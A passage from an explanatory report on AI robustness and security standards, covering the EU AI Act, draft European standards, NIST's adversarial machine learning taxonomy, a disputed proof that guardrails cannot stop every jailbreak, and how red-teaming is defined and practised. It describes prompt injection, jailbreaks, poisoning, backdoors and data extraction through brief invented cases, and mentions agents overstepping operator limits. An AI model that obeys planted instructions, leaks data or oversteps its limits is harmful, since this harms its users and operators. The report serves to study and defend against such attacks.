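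The classification has practical effects because, under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, some high-risk systems that satisfy that law also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This could cover a system's resistance to deliberately altered images, but not to rain. The European standards follow the same division. JTC 21's cybersecurity group deals with adversarial examples in prEN 18282, while another group is writing a separate standard on robustness, EN 18229-5. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of that project, three months after prEN 18282 went out for comment. AESIA had told companies to expect the robustness requirements in prEN 18229-2, but according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, that number now belongs to a standard on transparency.

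The draft CEN-CENELEC standard prEN 18282 also weakens the link between adversarial examples and intent. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Unlike the Act, it doesn't require anyone to have designed the input, so a speck of dust on a lens could produce an adversarial example.

AESIA's guide contains an example of how a test for accidental errors can miss a deliberate attack. A system flags complaints that are probably false. To test it, the provider takes equal numbers of true and false complaints, changes 5% of the words at random and checks whether the results change. This is a reasonable test for typing errors and chance differences in wording, but someone who learns which phrases make the system treat a complaint as true can deliberately use them in a false one.

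### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on photographs of road signs. It labels 95% of the clean photographs correctly, and 92% after the developer adds rain and blur. When the developer alters each photograph to mislead the classifier, keeping the size of the change within a fixed limit ε, it labels only 10% correctly. These figures are invented, but a gap like this is common in classifiers that haven't been trained to resist attacks.

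| Definition | Is the classifier robust? |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 and 25059: "any circumstances" | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723, as NIST quotes it: "a variety of circumstances" | Yes, if clean, rainy and blurred photographs are variety enough |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 (2010): invalid inputs or stressful conditions | Probably for rain and blur; altered photographs may not count |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3: specified changes and a threshold | With a threshold of 5 percentage points, yes for rain and blur (a drop of 3) and no for alterations (a drop of 85) |
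| Local robustness at the chosen ε | No for at least 850 photographs; unproven for the rest |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Arguably yes under paragraph 4; the altered photographs come under cybersecurity in paragraph 5 |

The classifier got 950 clean photographs right but only 100 altered ones, so the alterations turned at least 850 right answers into wrong ones. The classifier may be robust on the altered photographs it still got right, or the attack may have been too weak.

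A developer could also hide the problem by reporting an average. If 90% of the test photographs were clean, 9% had rain or blur and 1% were altered, the overall score would be 93.9%. That score would be accurate, but a buyer could learn almost nothing from it about what an attacker could do.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. The robustness figure is meaningful only if the provider also gives the performance measure, the scores before and after the change, and the kind and size of the change. For attacks, the provider should add ε and what the attacker knew, because an attacker with a copy of the network can usually find damaging alterations more easily than one who sees only its answers. The test chapter of prEN 18282 has separate clauses on attacker knowledge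 and acceptance criteria. If the provider claims a pass, it should also state the threshold and when it was set.

For the invented classifier, an informative report might read: "On 1,000 photographs of road signs, accuracy fell from 95% to 92% in simulated rain and blur. The limit set before testing was a drop of 5 points. Accuracy fell to 10% when an attacker with a copy of the network could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255." A buyer could use that report without knowing which definition of robustness the developer preferred.

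## How does NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy classify attacks?

A developer that reports how well its system withstands attacks has to specify which attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), provides NIST's vocabulary for this. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how AI systems learn from data, and of defences against them. The report's six authors came from NIST, the US and British governments' AI institutes, Northeastern University and Cisco. They sorted the attacks described in published research, reviewed the known defences and added a glossary.

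Following the report is voluntary. NIST offers it as a source of common terms for other standards and practical guides, and according to a footnote, it creates no legal requirement or "defense under any law". Legislators could still refer to it in a statute, as Texas did with NIST's guidance on generative AI.

### How the classification works

Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack by:

- the type of system, which is either predictive AI (a spam filter or a road-sign reader) or generative AI, which produces text, images or other content
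- the stage at which the attack happens, during training or after deployment
- the attacker's goal
- the attacker's capabilities, such as being able to change the training data or only to send questions to the finished model
- the attacker's knowledge of the system, from complete ("white-box") through partial ("gray-box") to almost none ("black-box")

An attacker can have full knowledge of a model but limited capabilities. Someone who downloads a published road-sign reader, for example, knows everything about it but can't alter the copy in another person's car. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, because the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users have. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test how a system performs against the strongest possible attacker.

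Three of the goals come from information security, but their meanings have shifted. An availability attack stops other people from getting timely and reliable use of the system, which is close to the ISO/IEC sense. ISO/IEC defines integrity as information being accurate and complete, whereas in NIST's taxonomy an attacker violates integrity by making the system do its job badly in a way that suits the attacker. For example, a sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign violates integrity even though it changes no records. NIST uses "privacy" in place of "confidentiality" because researchers in the field tend to use that word. Privacy therefore covers trade secrets, so a rival who works out how a model is built has committed a privacy attack even if no personal data leaks.

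The fourth goal, misuse, applies only to generative AI. The attacker wants to get around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. The taxonomy puts supply chain attacks under a fifth heading, although that describes where the attack enters rather than what the attacker wants. For example, a bank that buys a model from a dishonest supplier could suffer any of the other kinds of harm.

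The index numbers these five headings from NISTAML.01 (availability) to NISTAML.05 (supply chain) and lists 23 numbered attacks under them. The examples below are invented, and the table omits the prefix "NISTAML".

| Number | Attack | Listed under | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| .011, .026, .051 | Model poisoning | Availability (.011), integrity (.026), supply chain (.051) | Someone alters a fraud detector so that it stops working (.011) or ignores one gang's payments (.026), or supplies banks with the altered model (.051) |
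| .012 | Clean-label poisoning | Availability, integrity | Someone who can add training photographs, but not label them, makes a road-sign reader less accurate |
| .013 | Data poisoning | Availability, integrity | Spammers corrupt the messages that a spam filter learns from |
| .014 | Energy-latency | Availability | Certain images slow a classifier down so much that other users get no answers |
| .015 | Indirect prompt injection | Availability, integrity, privacy | A chatbot follows hidden instructions in a web page it is summarising |
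| .018 | Prompt injection | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse | A user talks a chatbot into ignoring its developer's instructions |
| .021, .023 | Clean-label backdoor, backdoor poisoning | Integrity; .023 also privacy | A face-recognition gate admits anyone who wears a certain badge |
| .022, .025 | Evasion, black-box evasion | Integrity | A sticker makes a car read a stop sign as a speed limit |
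| .024 | Targeted poisoning | Integrity | Corrupted training data makes a loan program approve one particular applicant |
| .027 | Misaligned outputs | Integrity | A chatbot recommends a fraudulent shop because a web page told it to |
| .031 | Model extraction | Privacy | A rival learns how a model is built by studying its answers |
| .032 | Reconstruction | Privacy | An outsider recovers part of a patient's record from a diagnostic model |
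| .033 | Membership inference | Privacy | An insurer works out that a cancer model learned from a certain person's data |
| .034 | Property inference | Privacy | A competitor learns what share of a bank's training records came from women |
| .035 | Prompt extraction | Privacy | A user gets a chatbot to reveal its developer's hidden instructions |
| .036 | Leaking information from user interactions | Privacy | A hijacked chatbot persuades a user to give her name and passes it on |
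| .037 | Training data attacks | Privacy | Someone tampers with the text that a chatbot learns from |
| .038 | Data extraction | Privacy | A chatbot repeats a private phone number from its training data |
| .039 | Compromising connected resources | Privacy | An email assistant forwards private messages to an outsider |

The numbering of attacks is not fully consistent. Prompt injection has one number under four goals, while model poisoning has three numbers, so anyone who cites an attack should also give the goal. The number .037 is listed under privacy but refers to a passage on training-time attacks in general, many of which have nothing to do with privacy. Two more numbers, .016 and .017, appear in the text but not in the index. NIST's web page announcing the edition lists evasion among the attacks on generative AI, whereas the index lists it only for predictive AI. *Robust AI Security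 and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), by the taxonomy's lead author, incorrectly cites "Misuse Violations" as .018, which is the number for prompt injection, instead of .04.

### Classifying one event

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI assistant to handle its email. An outsider sends a message that contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant forwards a customer's medical file to that person. An analyst could classify the event like this:

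1. The assistant writes text and acts on it, so the system is generative AI.
2. The company was already using the assistant, so the attack happened at the deployment stage.
3. The outsider wanted a confidential file, so the goal was a privacy compromise (.03).
4. The outsider never logged in but controlled something that the assistant read, a capability NIST calls "resource control". That makes the attack an indirect prompt injection (.015). In a direct one (.018), the attacker is the assistant's own user.
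5. The outsider knew nothing about how the model worked, so the attack was black-box.

The leak also has its own number, .039. Another analyst might add an integrity violation (.02), because the assistant served the outsider instead of the company. Vassilev and colleagues allow such combinations, so two companies could use the taxonomy correctly and still report different totals for the same events.

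### Failures with no attacker, and ordinary break-ins

The taxonomy leaves out design flaws that cause failures when nobody is attacking, such as inaccuracy. If the assistant had forwarded the file because it misunderstood an employee's request, the event would have no number in the taxonomy. The driverless car that hits a pedestrian in fog, case (a), is also outside it. If the car had instead hit her because a prankster's sticker made it misread a stop sign, the cause would be an evasion attack.

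This boundary is becoming harder to apply to AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent oversteps its operator's limits although neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" told it to. The definition covers part of what the taxonomy leaves out, but the operator may not be able to tell at first whether an event is a control incident or an attack. An agent that copies files to an outside server may have followed a hidden instruction in a document or acted without one, and the server's records could be the same in both cases. Until investigators know which happened, the operator is better off treating the event as both.

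The taxonomy also excludes ordinary hacking of the computers that run an AI system, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies". The theft in case (b), where thieves break into a developer's servers and copy a model's weights, seems to fit the definition of a privacy compromise, which mentions unauthorised access to weights. But the thieves use conventional hacking, and model extraction (.031) refers to learning about a model by querying it, so the theft may have no number in the index.

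### "Misaligned outputs" and misuse

Safety researchers usually call an AI system misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend, but NIST uses "misaligned outputs" (.027) for the results of an attack. The index entry leads to a passage headed "Integrity Attacks", which describes an outsider planting instructions that make a chatbot give false summaries, recommend fraudulent products or carry out a task for the attacker. A chatbot that learned in training to deceive its users would be misaligned in the researchers' sense, but it would not belong under .027 because nobody attacked it. Someone who searched incident records for .027 to study misalignment would therefore find cases of chatbots hijacked by outsiders.

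The misuse category covers case (c), the user who talks a chatbot into giving poison instructions. The taxonomy numbers the goal .04 and the method .018. Its label for the method, "prompt injection", is slightly inaccurate here. The glossary defines prompt injection as exploiting the way a system joins untrusted input to more trusted instructions, such as those from an application's designer. A user can jailbreak a model that has no such instructions, so the text of the report uses a broader term, "direct prompting attack".

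Many people would call the poison instructions a safety problem, but Vassilev and colleagues include jailbreaks because attackers use much the same techniques whatever a restriction is meant to prevent. The taxonomy can therefore classify the techniques without deciding which kinds of misuse matter. This is sensible for engineers who build defences, since a weakness that lets a user obtain a poison recipe will probably also work for a phishing email.

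However, the definition makes a misuse violation depend on the owner's rules. If the owner never restricted poison recipes, a user who asks for one and gets it has not circumvented anything, so there is no violation. A developer could therefore reduce its violation count by removing safeguards. The restriction need not concern safety either, since the definition gives preventing harm only as an example. Getting a chatbot in China to discuss a forbidden political subject is the same violation as getting a recipe for a nerve agent.

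The reason for limiting the category to generative AI is also unclear. A face-recognition service might refuse to search for photographs of children, and a stalker who got around the refusal would seem to meet the glossary's definition. Vassilev and colleagues say only that the goal is "especially relevant" to generative systems, which is true but doesn't rule out other systems.

NIST's taxonomy does not commit it to treating jailbreaks as only a security matter. Vassilev and colleagues write that adversarial machine learning is neither a complete solution to, nor a subset of, any one characteristic of trustworthy AI, and that work remains to be done on its relation to safety. Their glossary has no entries for safety, security or robustness. They rely on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for security, resilience and robustness.

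### No tolerable level of risk

Guide 51 defines safety in terms of a tolerable level of risk. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level because it varies too much between applications. Evaluators can therefore use the taxonomy to describe which attacks a system was secure against, but not to show that the system is secure enough.

Somebody still has to choose a level, because defences have drawbacks. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems built for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack, while those built to resist attacks may be less accurate and less fair. They suggest discarding any option if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the rest. Suppose version A of a road-sign reader gets 95% of ordinary photographs right and 10% of attacked ones, version B gets 90% and 60%, and version C gets 88% and 50%. This rule eliminates C, because B is better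 on both measures. But no calculation can settle whether A or B is better. A museum that sorts old photographs would probably choose A, and a carmaker might choose B or neither.

A separate NIST document, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025, preliminary draft), gives guidelines for managing the cybersecurity risks of AI. Its guidelines follow the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework rather than the taxonomy's numbered attacks.

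### From the first draft to the edition for agents

NIST published the first draft of its taxonomy in October 2019 (NIST, 2019) and replaced it with a new draft in March 2023. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the new draft, came out in January 2024 but is numbered as the 2023 edition, so citations may give either year.

The 2023 edition had no numbered index. When NIST announced the March 2025 edition, it listed the index and a restructured section on generative AI among the main changes. The new edition also changed the treatment of misuse. The 2023 edition already gave attackers of generative AI a fourth goal, "abuse", which it discussed under indirect prompt injection, where the attacker is an outsider. The 2025 edition renamed the goal and made the jailbreaking user its main example. Staff from the US AI Safety Institute and the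 UK AI Security Institute helped write that edition, which may help explain the change, since both institutes tested models for dangerous uses.

Both editions of the taxonomy exclude failures that no attacker caused. The 2023 edition lists "data or algorithm biases" among these failures, while the 2025 edition gives only inaccuracy as an example. The change probably makes no practical difference, because a hiring program that is biased by accident has not been attacked under either wording.

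NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November. Its publication number has changed from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102, and it uses "SI", the administration's new name for all AI. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents, which the 2025 edition covered in two paragraphs, and has a separate index for them alongside the general one. Agents deserve the extra attention because an attacker who hijacks one can make it run programs or send out data, not just write something false. The comment period closes on 18 December 2026. Until NIST finishes the new edition, a contract or test report that cites one of the numbers should name the March 2025 edition.

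### Other lists of attacks

Security teams also use ATLAS, a public collection of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. ATLAS is organized by the steps of an intrusion, from gathering information about the target to doing the damage. It includes conventional steps such as using stolen passwords, so teams can use it to describe the whole theft in case (b). NIST's taxonomy is better suited to comparing attacks on the model itself.

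OWASP, a software security foundation, ranks risks by importance. Its 2025 list for language models puts prompt injection first, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). The list also includes misinformation, which covers answers that a model makes up without any attacker. OWASP's list would therefore cover a hospital chatbot that invents a drug dose, but NIST's taxonomy would not.

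ETSI's security standard, EN 304 223, sets out provisions for developers and others to follow, and doesn't try to classify all attacks. The draft European cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, shares some of NIST's terms, including "direct prompt injection", but it classes model theft as an attack on confidentiality, whereas NIST would call it an attack on privacy. Companies could therefore classify the same theft differently depending on whether they sell in Europe.

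### Can fixed safeguards ever be enough?

In May 2026 the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's paper on whether a fixed set of guardrails could stop every jailbreak. Guardrails include filters, rules and training that makes a model refuse. In June, NIST announced the result as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

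Vassilev defines alignment and security in terms of a developer's policy, which divides prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The system is aligned if it processes the acceptable prompts and blocks the others, and secure if attackers can't force it out of alignment. Unlike most others in use, these definitions treat alignment as obeying a policy, whether or not the policy reflects human values, and every successful jailbreak as a security failure.

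The proof assumes that prompts are strings of text, that the guardrails amount to a finite program, and that this program accepts a statement only if it can check a proof of it. The argument adapts a theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, building on Kurt Gödel's work of 1931:

1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words.
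2. Choose a large number *n*. There are only finitely many computer programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each produces at most one prompt. For infinitely many unacceptable prompts *x*, it is therefore true that "every program that produces *x* is longer than *n* bits".
3. Suppose the guardrails could prove this statement for some *x*. A simple program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and print *x*.
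4. That program would be short. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits if *n* is a million. For large *n*, a program shorter than *n* bits would have produced *x*, which contradicts the statement it had just proved.

So there are true statements about unacceptable prompts that the guardrails can never prove. Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any policy.

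That conclusion does not follow from the argument as Vassilev set it out in December 2025. The unprovable statements concern the length of the shortest program that could produce a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without computing that length. The prompts in the argument even come from the set that the policy already blocks. A chatbot that refused every request would have a very short guardrail and nobody could jailbreak it, yet the theorem would still apply to it. Reaching the conclusion would also require assuming that the chatbot has to answer a wide range of requests and showing that no filter can separate those requests from all the harmful ones.

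Vassilev's informal argument starts from the ambiguity of human language. A historian, a student or a thief could ask how people break the encryption that banks use. If all three type the same words, a filter that sees only those words must treat them alike. The 2025 taxonomy cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it would then leave the model open to attack. Vassilev also points to a public competition in 2025 in which about 60,000 of some 1.8 million attacks on AI agents succeeded. Attackers could break nearly every agent within 10 to 100 tries.

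Real systems limit the length of prompts, so a complete list of the bad ones exists in principle. But nobody could test every prompt, because even 100-character prompts using only 26 letters and the space number about 10¹⁴³, and current models accept prompts thousands of times longer. Vassilev extends the theorem to these systems, but the extension has the same gap.

Vassilev's practical advice is sound even without the proof. He recommends that developers keep red teams searching for new jailbreaks, update the guardrails whenever they find one, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding the next jailbreak require more resources than attackers have. A standard could require developers to search continually, fix what they find within a set number of days, and keep records of both. An auditor could check whether they had done so, whereas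 no developer could show that it had met a requirement for a useful chatbot to resist every possible jailbreak.

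## What counts as red-teaming?

Vassilev advises developers to keep red teams searching for jailbreaks. That advice doesn't require an exact definition of a red team, but a regulator who made it a duty would need one. Official documents offer several. Older definitions, from military planning and computer security, describe a simulated attack on an organisation. Newer ones describe a test of an AI model or product, and some don't require anyone to attack it.

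### An imitation attack on an organisation

By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for a group that played the part of the Soviet Union (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). The term later spread to computer security. NIST's glossary page *red team* reproduces the US government's definition from CNSSI 4009 (2022), which describes a group with permission to attack an organisation as a real adversary might. The group aims to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work in real operating conditions.

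NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) distinguishes red-teaming from penetration testing. Penetration testers look for ways into a particular system, often in a laboratory. A red team tries to disrupt the organisation's operations, and may try to deceive its staff as well as attack its computers. Both sides agree on rules of engagement before the exercise starts.

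SP 800-53 doesn't require the testers to be outsiders. Independence, meaning freedom from conflicts of interest over the system, is a separate option, and organisations decide how much of it they need based on their own risk assessment. They also choose which exercises to hold and write them into a blank in the control's text. The security definition is therefore clear about the purpose of a red team but not about how long or how hard it must try.

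Some software buyers partly specify what red-teaming must involve. FedRAMP's *CA-8(2) requires Red Team exercises* applies to companies that sell cloud services to US agencies. They must hold red team exercises, write a plan covering the scope, methodology and approach, and report the results. An outside assessor must validate the plan and the report at the first assessment and again every year.

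Of the three invented cases, this kind of red team best fits the theft of a model's weights (b). It would probably miss the car's trouble with fog (a), because no adversary is involved. The jailbreak (c) is also a poor fit, because a user who gets a chatbot to give poison instructions hasn't compromised the developer's organisation.

### From an adversary to any flaw

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined "AI red-teaming" much more broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In the order's description, testers often work alongside the system's developers and under controlled conditions. The flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse. According to the order, dedicated red teams using adversarial methods "most often" do this testing.

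"Most often" describes the usual practice without requiring it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* pointed out that the definition is not limited to security and doesn't necessarily require adversarial attacks. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) described the term's expanded meaning in AI as covering any programme that lets users see which prompts produce bad outputs.

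Under this definition, both developers from the introduction red-teamed their models. The one that hired chemists and hackers for six weeks clearly qualifies, and the one that ran five hundred rude questions overnight also made a structured effort to find harmful outputs. Under the security glossary, neither obviously qualifies because neither had anyone attack the company, though the hired hackers came closer by imitating an adversary.

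There was good reason to widen the term, because a chatbot can insult or mislead people without any attacker, and a test that looked only for break-ins would miss this. However, the order could have called the broader checks "testing" and kept "red-teaming" for tests in which somebody tries to make the system fail. The choice of word mattered because the order directed NIST to write red-teaming guidelines and required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their red-teaming results.

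President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but much of its definition remains in NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024), a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework. The Texas law refers to this profile, so the definition's wording could still matter in court. NIST kept the references to structured testing, flaws and vulnerabilities, a controlled environment and collaboration with developers. It added inaccurate outputs to the examples and left out the sentence on dedicated red teams and adversarial methods. A later passage in the same appendix mentions stress-testing safeguards, which restores some of the adversarial sense.

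The profile classes red-teaming as a form of "structured public feedback", alongside focus groups and field testing. It describes four kinds:

- ordinary users, who bring their own experience and work best in large groups
- experts in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity
- a combination, in which experts might check or improve what ordinary users wrote
- people working with generative AI, which can cost less than people alone

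A hospital could therefore ask 200 patients to spend an afternoon looking for mistakes in its chatbot and call the exercise red-teaming. The test might be very useful, but it has little in common with a simulated attack on the hospital.

NIST sometimes uses the word more narrowly. In its ARIA pilot, NIST (2025) treated red teaming as one of three kinds of test, alongside model testing and field testing. The overnight run of rude questions would probably have counted there as model testing.

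### Europe, Asia and the planned ISO/IEC document

The EU's AI Act mainly uses the term "adversarial testing", which it doesn't define. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. Annex XI gives red-teaming as an example of such testing and requires developers to describe their "internal and/or external" adversarial testing in the technical documentation, so the Act itself doesn't require them to use outside testers.

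Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, lists Article 55 among the frameworks that guide red-teaming. This reasonably describes practice, although a developer could meet the article's requirements with another form of adversarial testing. The EU duty is also narrower than the US order's definition because the testing has to be adversarial and has to look for systemic risks.

The Code of Practice lists red-teaming among several methods of evaluating a model, along with benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter must give their evaluators adequate access, time and resources. They must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or they can't find anyone qualified. They include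 the results in a report to the EU's AI Office.

ISO/IEC has not yet published a definition of AI red-teaming. The planned technical specification TS 42119-7 is to supply definitions, methods for planning and carrying out the tests, and procedures for reporting the results. According to its scope statement, it will offer "technology-agnostic guidance" for all types of AI system. The project entered the work programme on 15 April 2025 (stage 20.00), and catalogues still list it as an approved work item, a stage well before publication.

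DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* assigns the red-teaming work to a joint group of SC 42, the AI committee, and SC 7, the software engineering committee. SC 27, the security committee, isn't part of that group. The scope also calls for methods aligned with ISO/IEC 29119, the general software testing standard, where appropriate. ISO/IEC's red-teaming may therefore look more like a documented software test than a simulated intrusion.

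The definition will matter because of another planned part, TS 42119-8, which is to contain requirements as well as guidance for assessing the quality of text-generating AI. ISO/IEC's abstract lists red teaming as one of the methods and part 7 as one of the foundations. Part 7 may only give advice, but an auditor applying part 8 would probably use part 7 to decide whether a company had done any red-teaming.

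Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to red-teaming methodology in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The guide treats red-teaming as checking, from an attacker's point of view, whether an AI system's safeguards work. It deals mainly with systems built on language models and covers each stage of an exercise, from forming the team to reporting the results and fixing the problems. The method resembles the one used in security, but the list of failures is much longer because the guide includes fairness and privacy in AI safety.

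Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its AI Verify Foundation treat red-teaming similarly in their governance framework for generative AI (2024). They distinguish it from benchmarking and describe it as people acting as hostile users to try to make the model fail, whether in safety, security or other areas. In late 2024 the authority ran a challenge in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four language models. This exercise would fall outside the US glossary's security-based definition.

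GB/T 45654, the main Chinese standard for generative AI services, doesn't require providers to have a team attack the service, so a Chinese provider could pass a demanding official assessment without doing what Singapore calls red-teaming. The think tank CAICT does include adversarial testing in its tests of models.

### Five points compared

| Document | What testers examine | Failures that count | Testers and independence | Access and time | Reporting |
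|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US security glossary and SP 800-53 | An organisation | Breaches of security or privacy | An authorised group; independence depends on risk | Rules of engagement, with no set minimum | Left to the organisation, except where FedRAMP requires a plan and report |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | An AI system | Any flaw or vulnerability | Usually a dedicated red team, often working with the developer | Not specified | Results to the government for the most powerful models |
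| NIST's Generative AI Profile | A model or system | Inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs, among others | The public, experts, both, or people with AI | Not specified | No set contents |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | A general-purpose model | Systemic risks | Internal or external; the Code normally adds independent evaluators | "Adequate" under the Code | Documentation; under the Code, a report to the AI Office |
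| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 (planned) | Any AI system | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published | Procedures planned |
| Japan's guide | Mainly systems built on language models | Safety in a broad sense, including fairness and privacy | A team that may include outsiders | Decided for each exercise | A report and plans for improvement |
| Singapore's framework | A generative model | Safety, security and other violations | People acting as hostile users | Not specified | No set contents |
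| GB/T 45654 (China) | A public generative AI service | The 31 listed risks | No attacking team required | No attack period set | Assessment supports registration |

None of the published documents sets a minimum length for a red-teaming exercise. This is a serious gap, because a team that finds nothing in an hour has learned much less than one that finds nothing in six months. The documents also differ on what should be tested. A developer could spend months attacking the model alone and never examine the finished product, where the model may be able to read email or make purchases.

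Critics have complained that red-teaming is too narrow in practice, despite the wide official definitions. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces the term's history to finding problems in plans and organisations as well as technical systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects that today's exercises concentrate on technical flaws in models, and describes red-teaming as critical thinking about whether a proposed solution suits a complex problem. On that view, a hospital's red team should ask whether staff will trust the chatbot too much, or whether the hospital should use one at all. None of the definitions in the table excludes those questions, but a developer can't answer them by testing a model in isolation.

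### What people have called red-teaming

The best early evidence on practice comes from a 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, who studied six exercises with public reports: tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also sorted 104 research papers by risk and general approach. Practices differed widely across the six exercises, but the sample is too small, and too limited to public exercises, to establish how common each practice was.

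Expert teams sometimes had few limits on their time. Two of the reports mentioned testing that lasted six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Most testers used the model through an ordinary interface, while some experts got versions without the safeguards. Testers who were short of time tended to return to whatever kind of failure was easiest to produce, so risks that took more work could go untested.

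Disclosure varied just as much. Only half of the six reports included examples of the harmful behaviour testers found, and one team released a full set of 38,961 attacks. Companies usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what experts cost. All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues warned that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater". But they found that in every case red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which is a strong reason to keep doing it.

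Feffer and colleagues' survey of 104 papers shows that researchers disagreed about which failures count. Of those papers, 69 dealt only with what the survey calls dissentive risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what is harmful. Another 19 dealt only with risks on which people agree, such as leaking private data, 14 covered both and two covered neither. The division is open to dispute. Feffer and colleagues classed bomb-making instructions as dissentive because some people would accept them in context, but many developers would class them as a risk on which people agree.

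Two years later, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed a larger and rather different sample of 38 exercises by people and 190 automated methods. They found that the instructions given to testers varied in thirteen ways, including length, the definition of harm, the expertise expected and the time allowed. Some testers were told little more than to "make the AI behave badly", while others were given a single risk area and its subdivisions. Some instructions did not define harm at all. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks.

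The sample was mostly published research, so it shows little about what companies do in private, but it does show that two teams can test the same system for the same general harm in almost entirely different ways. Feffer and colleagues conclude that results can't be interpreted without the instructions behind them. This is slightly overstated, since a confirmed dangerous answer is informative regardless of how the tester got it. Their point is much stronger when a test finds little, because the instructions may have directed the testers away from the problem.

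Red-teamers also describe their jobs in different ways. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at outsourcing firms spoke of simulating adversaries to find technical risks. A risk management expert described "testing in advance to avoid AI output harmful content", which sounds closer to content moderation. One team worked from a fixed list of keywords, which limited its ability to find harms nobody had thought of. Microsoft's team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), aims instead to imitate real attacks on complete products and go beyond safety benchmarks for models.

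Automation has made the boundary between red-teaming and benchmarking even less clear. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when researchers can treat attack success rates, the share of attempts that make a model fail, as measurements of safety. Suppose a script succeeds in 20 of 1,000 attempts on one model (2%), while experts succeed in five of 50 attempts on another (10%). The second model could still be safer, because the experts may have been better at attacking or may have counted more kinds of output as failures. Datasets also differ in what they count as a failure. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) compares how several datasets define harm, including one that defines it partly by whether a jailbreak succeeded.

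### What developers disclose

Developers commonly publish the results of pre-release tests in documents called model cards or system cards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared the documentation of five leading developers and found large differences in scope and depth. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 reported red-teaming by several outside organisations, while xAI's for Grok 4.1 focused on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks. In a wider sample of 100 model cards, more than 90% covered the technical categories, but often fewer than half covered the categories most important for safety.

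*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 10% on having outsiders repeat its tests of safeguards. The score was low partly because the developer's framework committed it to testing by "internal security teams, supplemented by external experts" but gave no detail on the process, the expertise or the methods.

Both studies measured what developers wrote, not what they did. A company may have tested its model thoroughly but published a short model card, or published a long one after testing the wrong things. But customers have only the documents, so they can't take into account work that a company doesn't describe.

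*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that computer security teams and their hosts agree on scope, threats, rules of engagement and legal questions before they begin, whereas AI red teams often have no explicit way of holding either side to account. It recommends that AI red teams adopt this practice, including legal protection for testers who act in good faith.

### Would a definition freeze the practice?

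To end the confusion, a standards committee could require everyone to use one definition. One objection is that AI red-teaming is young, so a fixed definition would tie developers to the methods in use when the committee wrote it. The evidence partly supports this. Most of the six exercises in the 2024 survey relied on people, while automated methods made up 190 of the 228 entries in the 2026 survey. A 2023 definition that required human testers would have excluded most of the later work, and one that covered only chatbots would have missed agents.

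Minimum reporting wouldn't have this effect, because it would leave developers free to choose the method and oblige them only to describe it. The questions that Feffer and colleagues proposed in 2024 apply equally to a crowd of volunteers, a team of chemists and a program that runs all night. A short version would ask for:

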